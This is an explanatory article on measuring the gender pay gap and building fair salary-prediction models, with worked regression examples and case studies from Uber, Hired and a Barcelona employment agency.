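# Predicting pay and the gender pay gap: fairness in regression and the choice of legitimate wage factors

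## What is the gender pay gap, and how does a regression divide it?

The gender pay gap is the difference between what men and women earn on average. Economists study it with statistical models that predict a worker's pay from *wage factors*, which are facts about the worker, the job and the employer, such as years of experience, schooling, occupation, rank, weekly hours or previous salary. Employers use similar models to set and audit salaries. Because the models learn from wages in which women earn less on average, they tend to predict lower pay for women too. Whether that is fair depends on which wage factors are legitimate reasons for a difference in pay and which stand in for gender.

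Labour economists studied this problem long before machine-learning researchers did. They wanted to know how much of the pay gap is associated with differences in characteristics such as experience and schooling, and how much remains between men and women whose recorded characteristics are the same. Their method divides the gap into these two parts and is simple enough to work by hand. Most later arguments about fair pay models depend on what the two parts mean.

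### The raw gap

The *raw gap* is the difference between men's and women's average pay before any adjustment. The average can be the mean (total pay divided by the number of workers) or the median (the pay of the middle worker when workers are ranked by pay). Pay can be hourly, weekly or annual. Official statistics use several of these combinations, which give different gaps.

The most frequent US figures compare weekly earnings. In the third quarter of 2026, women working full time had median earnings of $1,127 a week and men $1,352, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Usual Weekly Earnings of Wage and Salary Workers* (2026). The raw gap was therefore $225 a week, and women's pay was 83.4% of men's. The Census Bureau publishes an annual figure for people who worked full time all year. *American incomes finally top pre-pandemic levels, fighting against inflation all the way* (Rugaber,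 2026) reports that, by this measure, women earned nearly 84 cents for every dollar men earned in 2025, up from less than 81 cents in 2024. *Amid Rising Costs, the Gender Wage Gap Deepens Affordability Challenges for Women*, from the policy institute Center for American Progress (2026), notes that the gap had grown for two years before this rise.

Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, uses mean hourly pay instead. It calculates the difference between the average gross hourly earnings of male and female employees as a percentage of the men's average. For most countries the data cover only enterprises with ten or more employees. The EU average gap was 12% in 2023, according to *Europe Gender Pay Gap* by Destatis, the German statistical office. The gap was 19% in Latvia, about 18% in Germany, 2% in Italy and 1% in Belgium, and in Luxembourg women earned slightly more than men. Eurostat's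 *Gender statistics* explains that the measure is officially called "unadjusted" because it does not account for differences in education, labour market experience or type of job.

The EU's 12% gap and the American 16.6% (100 minus 83.4) are not directly comparable, because the EU figure is based on mean hourly pay and the American one on median weekly pay. Weekly pay, unlike hourly pay, depends on how many hours people work. Restricting the comparison to full-time workers only partly corrects for this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts anyone who usually works 35 hours or more as full-time, so a woman working 36 hours and a man working 50 both qualify, and his weekly earnings include his usual overtime pay. A mean also reflects pay differences among the highest earners, which a median does not. Among Americans with advanced degrees, for example, the best-paid tenth of men made at least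 $4,985 a week and the best-paid tenth of women at least $3,572.

Even within one country and one year, the measured pay gap depends on which workers are counted and which survey is used. For 2024 the economist Elise Gould, quoted in Marketplace's *Gender wage gap widened in 2024 for second year in a row* (2025), put full-time women's pay at 80.9% of men's on the Census Bureau's annual measure. The ratio fell to 75.6% when the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026) counted everyone with earnings, including part-time and part-year workers. The Census Bureau's *Equal Pay Day* (2026) gives 83% for full-time, year-round workers in the same year, based on a different and larger Census survey. The measures can also move in opposite directions. The annual Census ratio improved by about three points in 2025, while *The gender pay gap widened slightly in 2025*, from the Economic Policy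 Institute (EPI), where Gould works, found a slight deterioration using hourly wages. Gould said of the different measures that "they're all correct", though they may tell slightly different stories.

The comparison group makes a larger difference than any of this. According to Bureau of Labor Statistics medians for the third quarter of 2026, Black women working full time earned 95.6% as much as Black men but only 71% as much as white men. The gap also varied by age. Women under 25 earned 88.6% as much as men in their age group, while women aged 55 and over earned 78.1% as much.

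### A wage regression from the beginning

A regression is a formula, fitted to data, that predicts one quantity, the *outcome*, from others. Here the outcome is pay. Each wage factor has a *coefficient*, the amount predicted pay changes when that factor rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

Take an invented labour market with one wage factor, years of experience, and pay in dollars an hour. Among men, the fitted formula is

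pay = 15 + 1.0 × years of experience

The 15 is the *intercept*, the predicted hourly pay of a man with no experience. The coefficient 1.0 means that each additional year of experience goes with one more dollar an hour. A man with 12 years of experience therefore has a predicted wage of $27. If he earns $30, his *residual* is $3, the difference between his actual and predicted pay. Ordinary least squares, the usual fitting method, finds the intercept and coefficients that minimize the sum of the squared residuals. As a result, the residuals average exactly zero, so putting men's average experience into the formula gives their average pay.

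Among women in the same market the fitted formula is

pay = 14 + 0.9 × years of experience

Women start one dollar lower than men and gain 90 cents for each year of experience instead of a dollar. Men average 12 years of experience and women 10, so mean pay is $27 for men and $23 for women, a raw gap of $4.

*Controlling for* a wage factor means including it in the model, so that the comparison is between people with the same value of it. To get a single number for the gap that remains, an analyst can fit one regression to men and women together and include a *gender indicator*, which equals 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. Its coefficient is the difference in predicted pay between a woman and a man who have the same values of every other wage factor in the model. With no other factors, the coefficient is −4, the raw gap with a minus sign. Adding experience changes it to about −2.1, if the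 market has as many women as men and experience varies equally within each group. The coefficient describes a difference between groups, not how one applicant's pay would change if an employer learned her gender.

Economists usually predict the logarithm of pay rather than pay itself, because wages differ by proportions more than by fixed sums. A 5% rise is 75 cents for someone on $15 an hour and $3 for someone on $60, and a formula in dollars has to treat those as different effects. Pay also has a long upper tail, and the logarithm keeps a few very large salaries from dominating the fit. In a model of log pay, a small coefficient can be read roughly as a percentage difference, so a coefficient of −0.05 on the gender indicator means that women earn about 5% less than men with the same recorded wage factors.

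Reading a log coefficient as a percentage takes more care when the gap is large, because a percentage depends on its base. USAFacts' *What is the gender pay gap in the US?* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 women made about 84 cents for each dollar men made, and that men made 20% more than women. Both figures are right, since the first divides by men's pay and the second by women's. The difference in logarithms between $1,352 and $1,127 has the same size, 0.182, whichever group is the base. Exponentiating a log coefficient converts it to an exact percentage. Here exp(−0.182) is 0.834, so women made 16.6% less than men. A gap in average log pay differs slightly from the gap in average pay that a statistical office publishes, and both differ from a gap in medians, so the parts in a published study rarely add up to the headline figure.

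### Dividing the gap into two parts

With a separate formula for each group, the raw gap splits into two parts. Suppose women kept their average of 10 years of experience but were paid by the men's formula. Their average pay would be 15 + 1.0 × 10 = 25. The drop from the men's average of 27 to 25 comes only from the difference in experience, because both figures use the men's formula. The drop from 25 to the women's actual average of 23 comes only from the difference in formulas, because both figures use the women's experience.

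The first step is the *explained part*, the share of the raw gap that the model attributes to differences in the wage factors it includes. What is left is the *unexplained gap*, also called the adjusted gap: the difference that remains between men and women with the same recorded wage factors. Write a for an intercept, b for a coefficient and X for average experience, with M for men and W for women. Then

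raw gap = bM × (XM − XW) + [(aM − aW) + (bM − bW) × XW]

The term before the square bracket is the explained part, 1.0 × (12 − 10) = 2. The bracket is the unexplained gap, (15 − 14) + (1.0 − 0.9) × 10 = 2. With many wage factors, the explained part is a sum with one term for each factor, so published studies can assign a share of the gap to occupation or to hours.

An analyst could just as well use the women's formula instead of the men's. Men with their own 12 years of experience would then earn 14 + 0.9 × 12 = 24.8, and the split would change.

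| | With men's coefficients | With women's coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical average | women's experience, men's formula: 25 | men's experience, women's formula: 24.8 |
| Explained part | 27 − 25 = 2 | 24.8 − 23 = 1.8 |
| Unexplained gap | 25 − 23 = 2 | 27 − 24.8 = 2.2 |

The two answers differ because the pay gap between comparable workers in this market grows with experience, from 1 dollar at the start of a career to 2 dollars at 10 years and 2.20 at 12. Using men's coefficients measures the gap at women's average experience, while using women's coefficients measures it at men's average experience. The 20-cent difference between the answers is the two-year difference in average experience multiplied by the 10 cents a year by which the gap grows. Some analysts report it separately as an interaction term. The single regression with a gender indicator gave 2.1, between the two answers,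 because it uses the same experience coefficient, 0.95, for everyone.

The choice of coefficients depends on what we assume pay would look like without unequal treatment. Men's coefficients are appropriate if women would then earn what comparable men earn now, while women's coefficients are appropriate if men currently receive a premium they would lose. The choice makes little difference in this example, but the two results can differ widely when men and women have very different wage factors or returns to them, so reporting only one makes this choice for the reader.

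A finer division of the unexplained gap is less trustworthy than the total because it can depend on where the analyst starts counting experience. In the example, 1 dollar of the unexplained gap comes from the intercepts and 1 dollar from the experience coefficients, which seems to mean that half of it lies in starting pay and half in raises. If the analyst counts experience from the tenth year instead of from zero, the intercepts become 25 and 23. The total is still 2 dollars, but all of it now comes from the intercepts.

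The method is commonly called the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition. Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, devised the original in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates* (1955). She sorted populations into categories and separated the part of a difference in rates that came from the mix of categories from the part that came from different rates within them. For instance, two towns may have different death rates because one has more old people or because people of the same age die at different rates. Ronald Oaxaca brought a regression version into economics in his doctoral thesis at Princeton and published it in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets* (1973). Alan Blinder proposed a similar method the same year in *Wage Discrimination*. The regression version can handle a factor such as years of experience without cutting it into categories. It works on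 means, so it does not directly divide the gap in medians that American agencies publish. Despite the combined name, Oaxaca has argued that Kitagawa's method and the regression version coincide only in a special case.

### Why the unexplained gap is not a measure of discrimination

It is tempting to read "explained" as "justified" and "unexplained" as "discriminatory". Neither reading holds.

The unexplained 2 dollars can overstate or understate the pay difference between comparable workers when the data omit a factor that affects pay. Suppose night work carries a premium of 2 dollars an hour, half of the men and a quarter of the women work nights, and the data don't record shifts. If night work is unrelated to experience, it accounts for 50 cents of the unexplained gap (the 25-percentage-point difference in night work times 2 dollars). An employer could reasonably call that premium legitimate.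 If women have more schooling than men and the data omit it, the true difference between comparable workers is larger than 2 dollars, because women's extra schooling raises their pay and offsets part of the difference.

A recorded factor can also mislead when it measures the wrong thing. *School Quality and Black-White Relative Earnings* (1992), by David Card and Alan Krueger, gives a well-known case. Black men born in the American South had attended worse schools, so a year of schooling raised their pay by less than it raised white men's. A decomposition that records only years of schooling puts this difference in the unexplained part, where it looks like discrimination by employers, even though much of it came from discrimination by school authorities decades earlier.

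The explained part has the opposite weakness, because it can include the effects of discrimination. In the example, women's two missing years of experience account for 2 dollars of the gap. If those years are missing because employers refused to hire women, the 2 dollars are also a result of discrimination, but a model that controls for experience counts them as explained, which makes them seem innocent. The pay data would be identical if the women had spent the two years studying abroad, so the data can't distinguish the two cases. Serious discrimination can therefore exist even when the unexplained gap is zero, and a large unexplained gap doesn't prove that the present employer discriminates.

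The decomposition describes precisely how much of the pay gap is associated with the recorded differences between men and women, given the stated coefficients. An employer whose adjusted gap is 8% has something to investigate, and can start with explanations other than the wage factors already in the regression.

### Pay as a test case for fair regression

In machine learning, *regression* means predicting a number, while *classification* means sorting cases into categories such as "hire" and "reject". Much of the early research on fairness concerned classification, where a prediction is either right or wrong and researchers can compare how often each group gets the favourable result. A salary prediction can be 50 cents too low or 20 dollars too high, so a fairness requirement for it has to deal with the size and direction of errors, and with whole distributions of predictions instead of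 a single rate for each group.

The pay gap is also unusually well documented. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has tracked the ratio of women's to men's weekly earnings every quarter since early 1979, when women made 62 cents for each dollar men made, according to USAFacts. Researchers who build a fair salary model can therefore compare the gap in its predictions with the gap measured in official surveys.

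Nearly every useful wage factor is related to gender, which makes the case hard. Men and women differ in experience and weekly hours, and most visibly in occupation. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women held 69% of full-time office and administrative support jobs in the United States in the third quarter of 2026, and under 4% of full-time construction and extraction jobs. Median weekly pay was $1,011 in the office jobs and $1,172 in construction and extraction. Occupation helps predict pay, but it also carries much of the information that a gender column would.

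## How can a salary model that never sees gender reproduce the gap?

An employer worried about a biased salary model will often delete the gender column before fitting the model. Two people whose records are otherwise identical then get the same prediction, but the model usually still reproduces the gap through the remaining wage factors.

### Where employers use salary predictions

Employers set pay ranges using estimates of the going rate for a job from pay consultancies and job sites. Some employers also predict salaries for individuals. *Machine Learning Based Method for Deciding Internal Value of Talent* (2022) describes a predictor that a research organization in the Basque Country used to negotiate with recruits and decide raises. The wage factors included degrees, publications, projects and seniority category. The organization had performance data for 76 of its 131 researchers. The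 recruitment model's average error was below 4%.

The developers call the prediction "a reference value free of any human bias", which is a stronger claim than their tests support. The 4% is the difference between the predictions and salaries that the organization's managers had already set, so a model could score just as well by copying any bias in those salaries. The developers found that gender had little influence on the predictions, but a gender column adds little to a model when seniority and publications already carry the same information.

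Pay-equity software compares each employee's actual salary with a predicted one and looks for people who earn less than predicted. *Understanding predicted compensation*, a help page from the software vendor beqom, describes a model that predicts the logarithm of salary by adding up coefficients for time in role, number of direct reports, education, job family, grade and location. For a Grade 5 employee in operations with a bachelor's degree and three years in the role, the sum is 11.061, which converts to a salary of 63,644. The model leaves gender out so that the prediction reflects "objective, job-related factors only".

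Moving the same employee to Grade 6 would raise the prediction to about 73,100. If her manager kept her at Grade 5 because she is a woman, the software would still give 63,644 as her fair salary, and she would look correctly paid.

### Why deleting the column fails

A hypothetical firm employs 100 men and 100 women. It pays every man $20 an hour and every woman $16, regardless of department. Its warehouse employs 80 men and 20 women, and its office employs the other 20 men and 80 women.

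A regression that includes both gender and department gets this right. The coefficient on the gender indicator is −4 and the coefficient on office work is zero. Without the gender column, the best the regression can do is predict each department's average pay:

- warehouse: (80 × 20 + 20 × 16) / 100 = $19.20
- office: (20 × 20 + 80 × 16) / 100 = $16.80

Office work now has a coefficient of −2.40, although it has no effect on pay at this firm. The coefficient picks up part of the gender difference, so the predictions reproduce part of the gap.

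| | Actual pay | Average predicted pay |
|---|---|---|
| Men | $20 | 0.8 × 19.20 + 0.2 × 16.80 = $18.72 |
| Women | $16 | 0.2 × 19.20 + 0.8 × 16.80 = $17.28 |
| Gap | $4 | $1.44 |

The same thing happens in any regression of this kind. Let W be the gender indicator, let X be a wage factor, and suppose that

pay = a + b × X − g × W

where g is the unexplained gap. When W is missing, least squares replaces it with the best available guess, the value of W predicted from X. Writing Ŵ for that guess,

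predicted pay = a + b × X − g × Ŵ

At the invented firm the guess is 0.8 for anyone in the office and 0.2 for anyone in the warehouse, since those are the shares of women there. The office prediction is therefore 20 − 4 × 0.8 = 16.80, as before. Averaging over men and women gives

predicted gap = b × (XM − XW) + g × R²

Here R² is the share of the variation in gender that the wage factors account for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The term with b is the explained part of the gap, which the model reproduces in full. The model also reproduces a share of the unexplained gap equal to R². For department, R² is 0.36, so the model reproduces 0.36 × $4 = $1.44 of the unexplained gap, as shown in the table. Flexible methods such as random forests can pick up combinations of factors that a simple formula misses, so they often predict gender more accurately and reproduce more of the gap.

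Deleting the gender column also changes who loses. The model predicts a wage of $16.80 for the 20 men in the office, who earn $20, because their records look like those of the women there. For the 20 women in the warehouse, it predicts a higher wage than they earn.

Leaving gender out of the model also makes pay-equity software understate the gap. Women at this firm earn $1.28 less than predicted on average and men earn $1.28 more, so an auditor who compares the two finds a gap of $2.56 between comparable workers. The true gap is $4, because the model's predictions are already $1.44 lower for women on average. An analyst can avoid this error by including gender when fitting the model and then predicting everyone's pay as if they were men, which gives $20 for all 200 workers. This method requires the employer to collect the gender data it wanted to delete.

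### Weak signals add up

Department was a strong clue to gender, but a model can also reproduce the gap from many weak clues. Suppose a résumé records many yes-or-no facts, each true of 60% of women and 40% of men, none of which affects pay. Guessing a person's gender from one such fact is right 60% of the time. If the facts are unrelated to each other among people of the same gender, guessing from the majority of them is right much more often. The last column below shows how much of a $4 unexplained gap returns in a regression that uses these facts but not gender, with equal numbers of men and women.

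| Number of facts | Gender guessed correctly | Gap in predicted pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $0.16 |
| 9 | 73% | $1.09 |
| 25 | 85% | $2.04 |
| 101 | 98% | $3.23 |

Facts on real résumés overlap, so accuracy rises more slowly than this, but it still rises. *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (2021) trained models to predict applicants' self-reported gender from about 709,000 résumés from information-technology firms, then removed information in stages. It took out names, email addresses and links, then words such as "salesman" and "waitress", then hobbies, and finally the terms that had helped the models most. The résumés held a significant amount of gendered information. Deleting the most telling terms removed much of it, but beyond a certain point a screening algorithm trained on the remaining text performed worse.

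Other documents can also reveal gender. *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters* (2026) used letters for applicants to a medical residency program, with every name and pronoun changed to a female one. Models still identified the applicant's gender with 63% accuracy, and with 60% after the researchers also masked the most revealing words. A score that weights both genders equally was only 57% before the masking, so these letters revealed gender only weakly. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender was still recoverable from German résumés without names or gendered job titles, but a language model had written the résumés, and real applicants may write differently. Career histories can reveal gender even without free text.

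Removing every clue to gender would also remove information that employers have reason to want. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), a test of language models on anonymized résumés, acknowledges that hobbies and activities may indicate relevant skills as well as a person's background.

### Three routes into the predictions

A salary model learns to predict the wages in its training data. If an employer underpaid women, the most accurate model is one that predicts the underpayment, and more of the same data only makes that prediction more precise. If the invented firm had paid everyone $18, the office coefficient would have been zero no matter how many women worked there.

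**Factors that stand in for gender.** A model with no gender column can reproduce the gap only through other factors that are correlated with gender. A *proxy* is a wage factor that adds information about gender to a prediction but isn't an acceptable reason for the difference in pay. Department was purely a proxy at the invented firm because it had no effect of its own on pay. Real wage factors such as occupation are rarely so clear-cut, because a single coefficient combines the factor's own effect on pay with the information it carries about gender.

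**The data may include few women in some jobs.** Suppose hourly pay among similar engineers has a standard deviation of $6. The average for 100 men is then uncertain by about 60 cents, and the average for 4 women by $3. That error can go in either direction, but a model with few examples of a group often applies a pattern from the rest of the data. If career breaks are associated with lower pay across the company but not among engineers, four women engineers are too few to show the exception, and the model may apply the company-wide reduction to them. This can happen even if the firm has always paid its engineers fairly. More data does help in this case. The Basque organization had only five principal researchers, so any estimate of how it paid women at that rank rested on five people at most.

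### Uber: a fixed formula and a 7% gap

A gap can also appear without a model trained on unequal wages. Uber paid its American drivers by a gender-blind formula based on the distance and duration of each trip, with higher rates at busy times. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy*, Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021) examined the earnings of more than a million drivers and found that men earned roughly 7% more an hour than women.

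Three factors accounted for the whole difference. Nearly half came from driving speed, since a faster driver completes more trips an hour. About a third came from experience. Drivers learn where and when to work, and those with more than 2,500 trips earned about 14% more an hour than those with fewer than 100. Women drove fewer hours a week and left the platform sooner, so they had less time to learn. The remaining fifth came from where people drove, which depended largely on where they lived and to a lesser extent on safety. Cook and colleagues found no sign that customer discrimination contributed.

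In the equation above, the whole 7% is in the explained part. That leaves no unexplained gap for a proxy to reproduce, and removing gender from the formula would change nothing because the formula does not include it.

That still leaves open whether each factor is a legitimate reason for lower earnings. Experience made drivers more productive, but a woman may have less of it because she looks after children in the evening. Location is even harder to judge. A woman who avoids a profitable area because she finds it dangerous is making a choice, but most men don't face that choice on the same terms. The study describes the differences as arising from "preferences and constraints", and the earnings data don't show how much comes from each. People who think a company should pay only for completed trips will find nothing wrong with the formula, while those who think the company should offset a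 risk that falls mainly on women will object to it.

### Hired: the salary a candidate asks for

On Hired.com, a recruitment platform mainly for engineers, every candidate had to state a desired salary. Before any interview, companies saw this *ask* beside the résumé and made a *bid*, the salary at which they would be willing to hire the candidate. The platform also recorded the final offer if a company hired the candidate. In *The Role of the Ask Gap in Gender Pay Inequality*, Roussille (2024) analysed 113,777 candidates, 463,860 bids and 7,582 final offers.

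The bids are unusually good data for this purpose because the researcher had nearly all the information that companies had when bidding. Résumé characteristics alone accounted for 82% of the variation in bids, and adding the ask raised this to 95%. The bid equaled the ask in 77% of cases.

| Women's shortfall relative to men | Raw gap | Same résumé characteristics | Same characteristics and same ask |
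|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | 6.6% | 2.9% | – |
| Bid | 3.3% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Final offer | 4.8% | 1.4% | −0.9% |

The negative figure means women received slightly more. The ask gap was close to zero among candidates early in their careers and reached 5.4% among those with 15 to 20 years of experience. Companies could usually see a candidate's first name and photograph, so they were not blind to gender. But given the ask, a salary model trained on these bids would reproduce the lower bids made to women almost exactly, without a name or photograph. An audit that controlled for the ask would find almost no unexplained gap.

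These figures don't show that low asks caused low bids, because controlling for the ask also removed most of the reward for experience. Without this control, candidates with more than 15 years in their occupation received bids 0.291 higher in log pay than those with under two years. With it, the difference was only 0.031. That drop doesn't show that companies pay for experience only because experienced candidates ask for more. As Roussille points out, such candidates ask for more because they can command more, and part of the effect on the gender coefficient could be mechanical in the same way.

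A change to the website gave better evidence. In mid-2018 Hired began filling in the ask box, previously empty, for San Francisco software engineers. It used the median bid over the past 12 months for people with the same job title, location and experience. Hired didn't tell companies about the change. Women then asked for 3.2% more, while men asked for about the same as before. The adjusted ask gap went from 2.9% to −0.6%, and the adjusted bid gap from 2.5% to −0.3%.

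Women did not appear to receive fewer bids as a result. Relative to men, they received 0.19 more bids on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 fewer to 0.55 more. The evidence on final salaries is much weaker. It comes from only 2,476 offers, and the estimate suggests a smaller gap but is too imprecise to establish one. The study also had no comparison group that kept the empty box. Roussille partly addresses this by showing that the gap predicted from candidates' résumés stayed the same, so a change in who joined the platform is an unlikely explanation.

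It is debatable whether the ask is a legitimate wage factor, although a company can say that it treated everyone alike by offering what they wanted. Filling in a box closed the gap in bids without changing anyone's skills. Roussille thinks the most likely explanation is that women had underestimated the market rate for people like themselves. If so, the ask reflected what candidates knew about salaries as well as what their work was worth. Companies did behave as if it contained some information about the work, since candidates who asked for somewhat more than similar people tended to receive more bids. The same difficulty arises with previous pay, and some laws restrict its use.

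The prefilled median was a simple salary prediction that did not use gender, and it narrowed the gap. It could do so because about 80% of the candidates were men, so the median mostly reflected the bids men received. In an occupation where most candidates were women and received lower bids, the same calculation would have suggested a lower salary to everyone.

### Barcelona: lower-paying vacancies

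Pay can also diverge before anyone makes an offer, when a recruiter decides which vacancies a person is considered for. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, August 2026) audits Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, where analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue and send shortlists to employers. The audit covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs between September 2017 and September 2022.

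Women were 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the vacancies matched to women had an average minimum salary of €16,492, which was €1,147 less than the €17,639 average for men. A gap remained within 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12 of them. It was largest in internet and technology, at €2,012.

These are the minimum salaries employers offered for the vacancies, not what anyone went on to earn. The agency doesn't systematically collect results from employers after it sends a shortlist, so the audit can't measure a pay gap among the people hired. The comparison holds sector constant but not working hours, so part-time vacancies with lower minimum salaries could explain some of the difference.

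Shortlisting followed a similar pattern. For vacancies paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of the women and 9.45% of the men, while below €15,000 there was no significant difference. For full-time jobs the rates were 9.0% for women and 11.9% for men, and for part-time jobs the rate was slightly higher for women. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences can't explain the full-time result, because analysts, not candidates, choose the matches. That seems too strong, since a candidate's profile may reflect the hours they want.

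It is also unclear whether this system ignored gender. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex, and the agency keeps no record of which filters they used. The differences could therefore come from analysts filtering by sex, from search terms that stand in for sex, or from differences between the candidates themselves. Gender is missing from 24% of the records. The data also contain no skills, qualifications or work experience, so nobody can use them to compare equally qualified women and men. Any argument that legitimate factors explain the €1,147 would have to start with that comparison.

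## When is a salary prediction fair, and what does fairness cost in accuracy?

Deleting the gender column restricts a salary model's inputs, but most fairness criteria in machine learning apply to its predictions. They compare the predictions for women and men, or the errors in those predictions. Four criteria matter most when the prediction is a number, and the same model can pass one and fail another.

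### Four criteria

In the formulas below, Y is a person's recorded pay and Ŷ is the pay that the model predicts.

*Demographic parity* requires the predictions to have the same distribution for women and men:

P(Ŷ ≤ t | woman) = P(Ŷ ≤ t | man) for every salary t

Under demographic parity, a model that predicts $20 an hour or less for 30% of men must do so for 30% of women too. A weaker form, mean demographic parity, requires only equal averages. Suppose a model predicts $30, $40 and $50 for three men and $38, $40 and $42 for three women. Both groups average $40, so the model meets the weaker standard, but it fails the full one because it predicts $50 for one man and no more than $42 for any woman. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel, 2026) argues that equal averages are sometimes enough, for instance when a job platform recommends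 salaries, and that forcing the whole distributions to match can reduce accuracy for no purpose.

*Conditional parity* compares only people with equal legitimate factors. With L for those factors,

average(Ŷ | woman, L = l) = average(Ŷ | man, L = l) for every value l

Under this criterion, the average predicted salary can still be lower for women than for men if women have less of a legitimate factor that raises pay. If an employer counts no factor as legitimate, the criterion is the same as the weaker form of demographic parity.

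*Equal error* requires the model to be as accurate for women as for men:

average((Ŷ − Y)² | woman) = average((Ŷ − Y)² | man)

*Calibration* requires predictions to be right on average at every level. Women with a predicted wage of $20 should earn $20 on average, and so should men:

average(Y | woman, Ŷ = v) = average(Y | man, Ŷ = v) = v for every v

The invented firm with two departments, where every man earns $20 an hour and every woman $16, shows how far these criteria differ. One model predicts each gender's actual wage. A second has no gender column and predicts each department's average wage. A third predicts $18 for everyone.

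| | $20 for men, $16 for women | $19.20 for warehouse, $16.80 for office | $18 for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in average predictions | $4 | $1.44 | $0 |
| Demographic parity | fails | fails | passes |
| Parity within departments | fails | passes | passes |
| Average squared error, men / women | 0 / 0 | 2.56 / 2.56 | 4 / 4 |
| Calibrated within each gender | passes | fails | fails |

### Criteria that treat recorded pay as the truth

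All three models pass equal error, including the one that reproduces the whole gap. Calibration is stricter, but it rules out the wrong models, since only the one with the $4 gap passes. Any salary model that is calibrated for both women and men must reproduce the raw gap. If women with a predicted wage of v earn v on average, for every v, then women's average prediction equals their average pay, and the same is true for men.

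A related criterion, equalized residuals, requires the average of Ŷ − Y to be the same for both genders. This prevents a model from overestimating men while underestimating women, but the gap in average predictions again equals the gap in average recorded pay. Equalized odds doesn't correct for underpayment either. It compares women and men with similar recorded pay, so it compares an underpaid woman with low-paid men.

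Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, built a wage model that shows the problem in practice. In their example, a company predicts each employee's hourly wage and flags people who earn much less than predicted as possibly underpaid. The fairness constraint forces each gender's average prediction to match its average recorded wage almost exactly, and does the same for groups defined by age, marital status, degree and managerial rank. The model met every constraint. But this means that women earn, on average, what the model predicts for them, even if their pay is low. Under such a constraint, the invented firm could predict $20 and $16 and would flag nobody.

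Equal error is also hard to achieve because the same wage factor can predict one gender's pay better than the other's. In *Maximin Relative Improvement*, Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) measured how much single factors reduced the error in predicting the incomes of full-time, year-round employees in each US state in 2018. In California, marital status reduced the error nearly twice as much for men as for women. Marriage is linked to higher earnings much more strongly for men than for women, so being married does little to predict a woman's income. Across states, the median ratio of men's reduction to women's was 1.62, but it ranged from 0.71 to 2.18, so the pattern does not hold everywhere. Education tended to reduce the error more for women than for men, and in North Dakota the reduction was about three times as large for women.

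A company that wants equal accuracy for two groups may have to make its predictions worse for the group whose incomes are easier to predict. Han and colleagues propose measuring how much a model improves on a crude baseline for each group, such as predicting the average income for everyone, as a share of the best improvement possible for that group. They would then choose the model that makes the smaller of the two shares as large as possible. This is a better way to compare groups whose incomes are not equally predictable, but a model that copied recorded incomes perfectly would still score 100% for both. The measure also rewards using marital status because it predicts income well, although few employers would defend it as a reason to pay someone more.

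Error criteria can show that a model is unreliable for women because the data include few of them, as with the four women engineers whose average pay was uncertain by $3, but not that the employer paid those engineers too little.

### Three methods of enforcing parity

The simplest method changes an ordinary linear regression. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013), in *Controlling Attribute Effect in Linear Regression*, minimize squared error subject to the condition that women and men have the same average prediction. In a linear model, a group's average prediction is the prediction for its average wage factors, so the condition is a single equation:

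b₁ × (difference in average factor 1) + b₂ × (difference in average factor 2) + … = 0

The coefficients can take any values that make the differences cancel out. To allow for legitimate factors, the method sorts people into strata and applies the condition within each one. Sorting by many factors would leave most strata nearly empty, so the method uses the legitimate factors alone to estimate how likely each person is to be a woman, then groups people with similar probabilities. Differences between strata then count as justified.

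Conditional parity's weakness is that a stratum can be defined by a proxy for gender. If the strata are departments, the invented firm's least-squares solution is again the department averages, which satisfy conditional parity but keep the $1.44 gap. Predicting $18 or $20 for everyone would also satisfy it, but the department averages are closer to the recorded wages. Other methods block individual causal paths from gender to pay, but someone still has to decide which paths are acceptable.

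Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, wanted a method that would work with any kind of model, including those without coefficients to constrain. It turns fair regression into a series of ordinary fitting problems:

1. Choose a grid of salary thresholds. At each threshold, the share of women with predictions below it may differ from the share of the whole workforce by at most a chosen tolerance, and the same applies to men.
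2. Give each of these limits a price, and fit a model that minimizes prediction error plus the price of any violations.
3. Raise the prices of the limits that the model violates, fit again, and repeat until the violations are small enough.

The result is a mixture of the fitted models, and the program picks one at random for each prediction. Two people with identical records can get different predicted salaries, which an employer would find hard to explain. The same approach can cap the prediction error for each group instead, but this has the weakness of every criterion that relies on recorded pay.

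Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, start from an ordinary model that uses gender and adjust its predictions afterwards. For each person, the method finds the rank of the prediction among people of the same gender. It then looks up the predicted salary at that rank for men and for women, and averages the two. With pM and pW for the shares of men and women, and QM(r) and QW(r) for the predictions at rank r,

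fair prediction = pM × QM(r) + pW × QW(r)

For three men and three women with predicted hourly pay in dollars, the calculation is:

| Rank within gender | Man | Woman | Fair prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 30 | 24 | 27 |
| Middle | 40 | 32 | 36 |
| Highest | 50 | 40 | 45 |

Chzhen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the adjusted predictions have the lowest expected squared error of any that satisfy demographic parity. In the example, the method lowers men's predictions and raises women's by 3, 4 and 5 dollars, so the average squared change is 16.7. Raising only women's predictions, to match the men's 30, 40 and 50, would also achieve parity, but the average squared change would be 33.3.

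When the groups differ in size, the result is closer to the larger group's predictions. With twice as many men as women, the man and woman in the middle pair would each get $37.33. Together they would cost $74.67 instead of $72, and Chzhen and colleagues describe the difference as the extra money needed for fairness. But the total for the whole workforce stays the same, because two men lose $2.67 each for every woman who gains $5.33.

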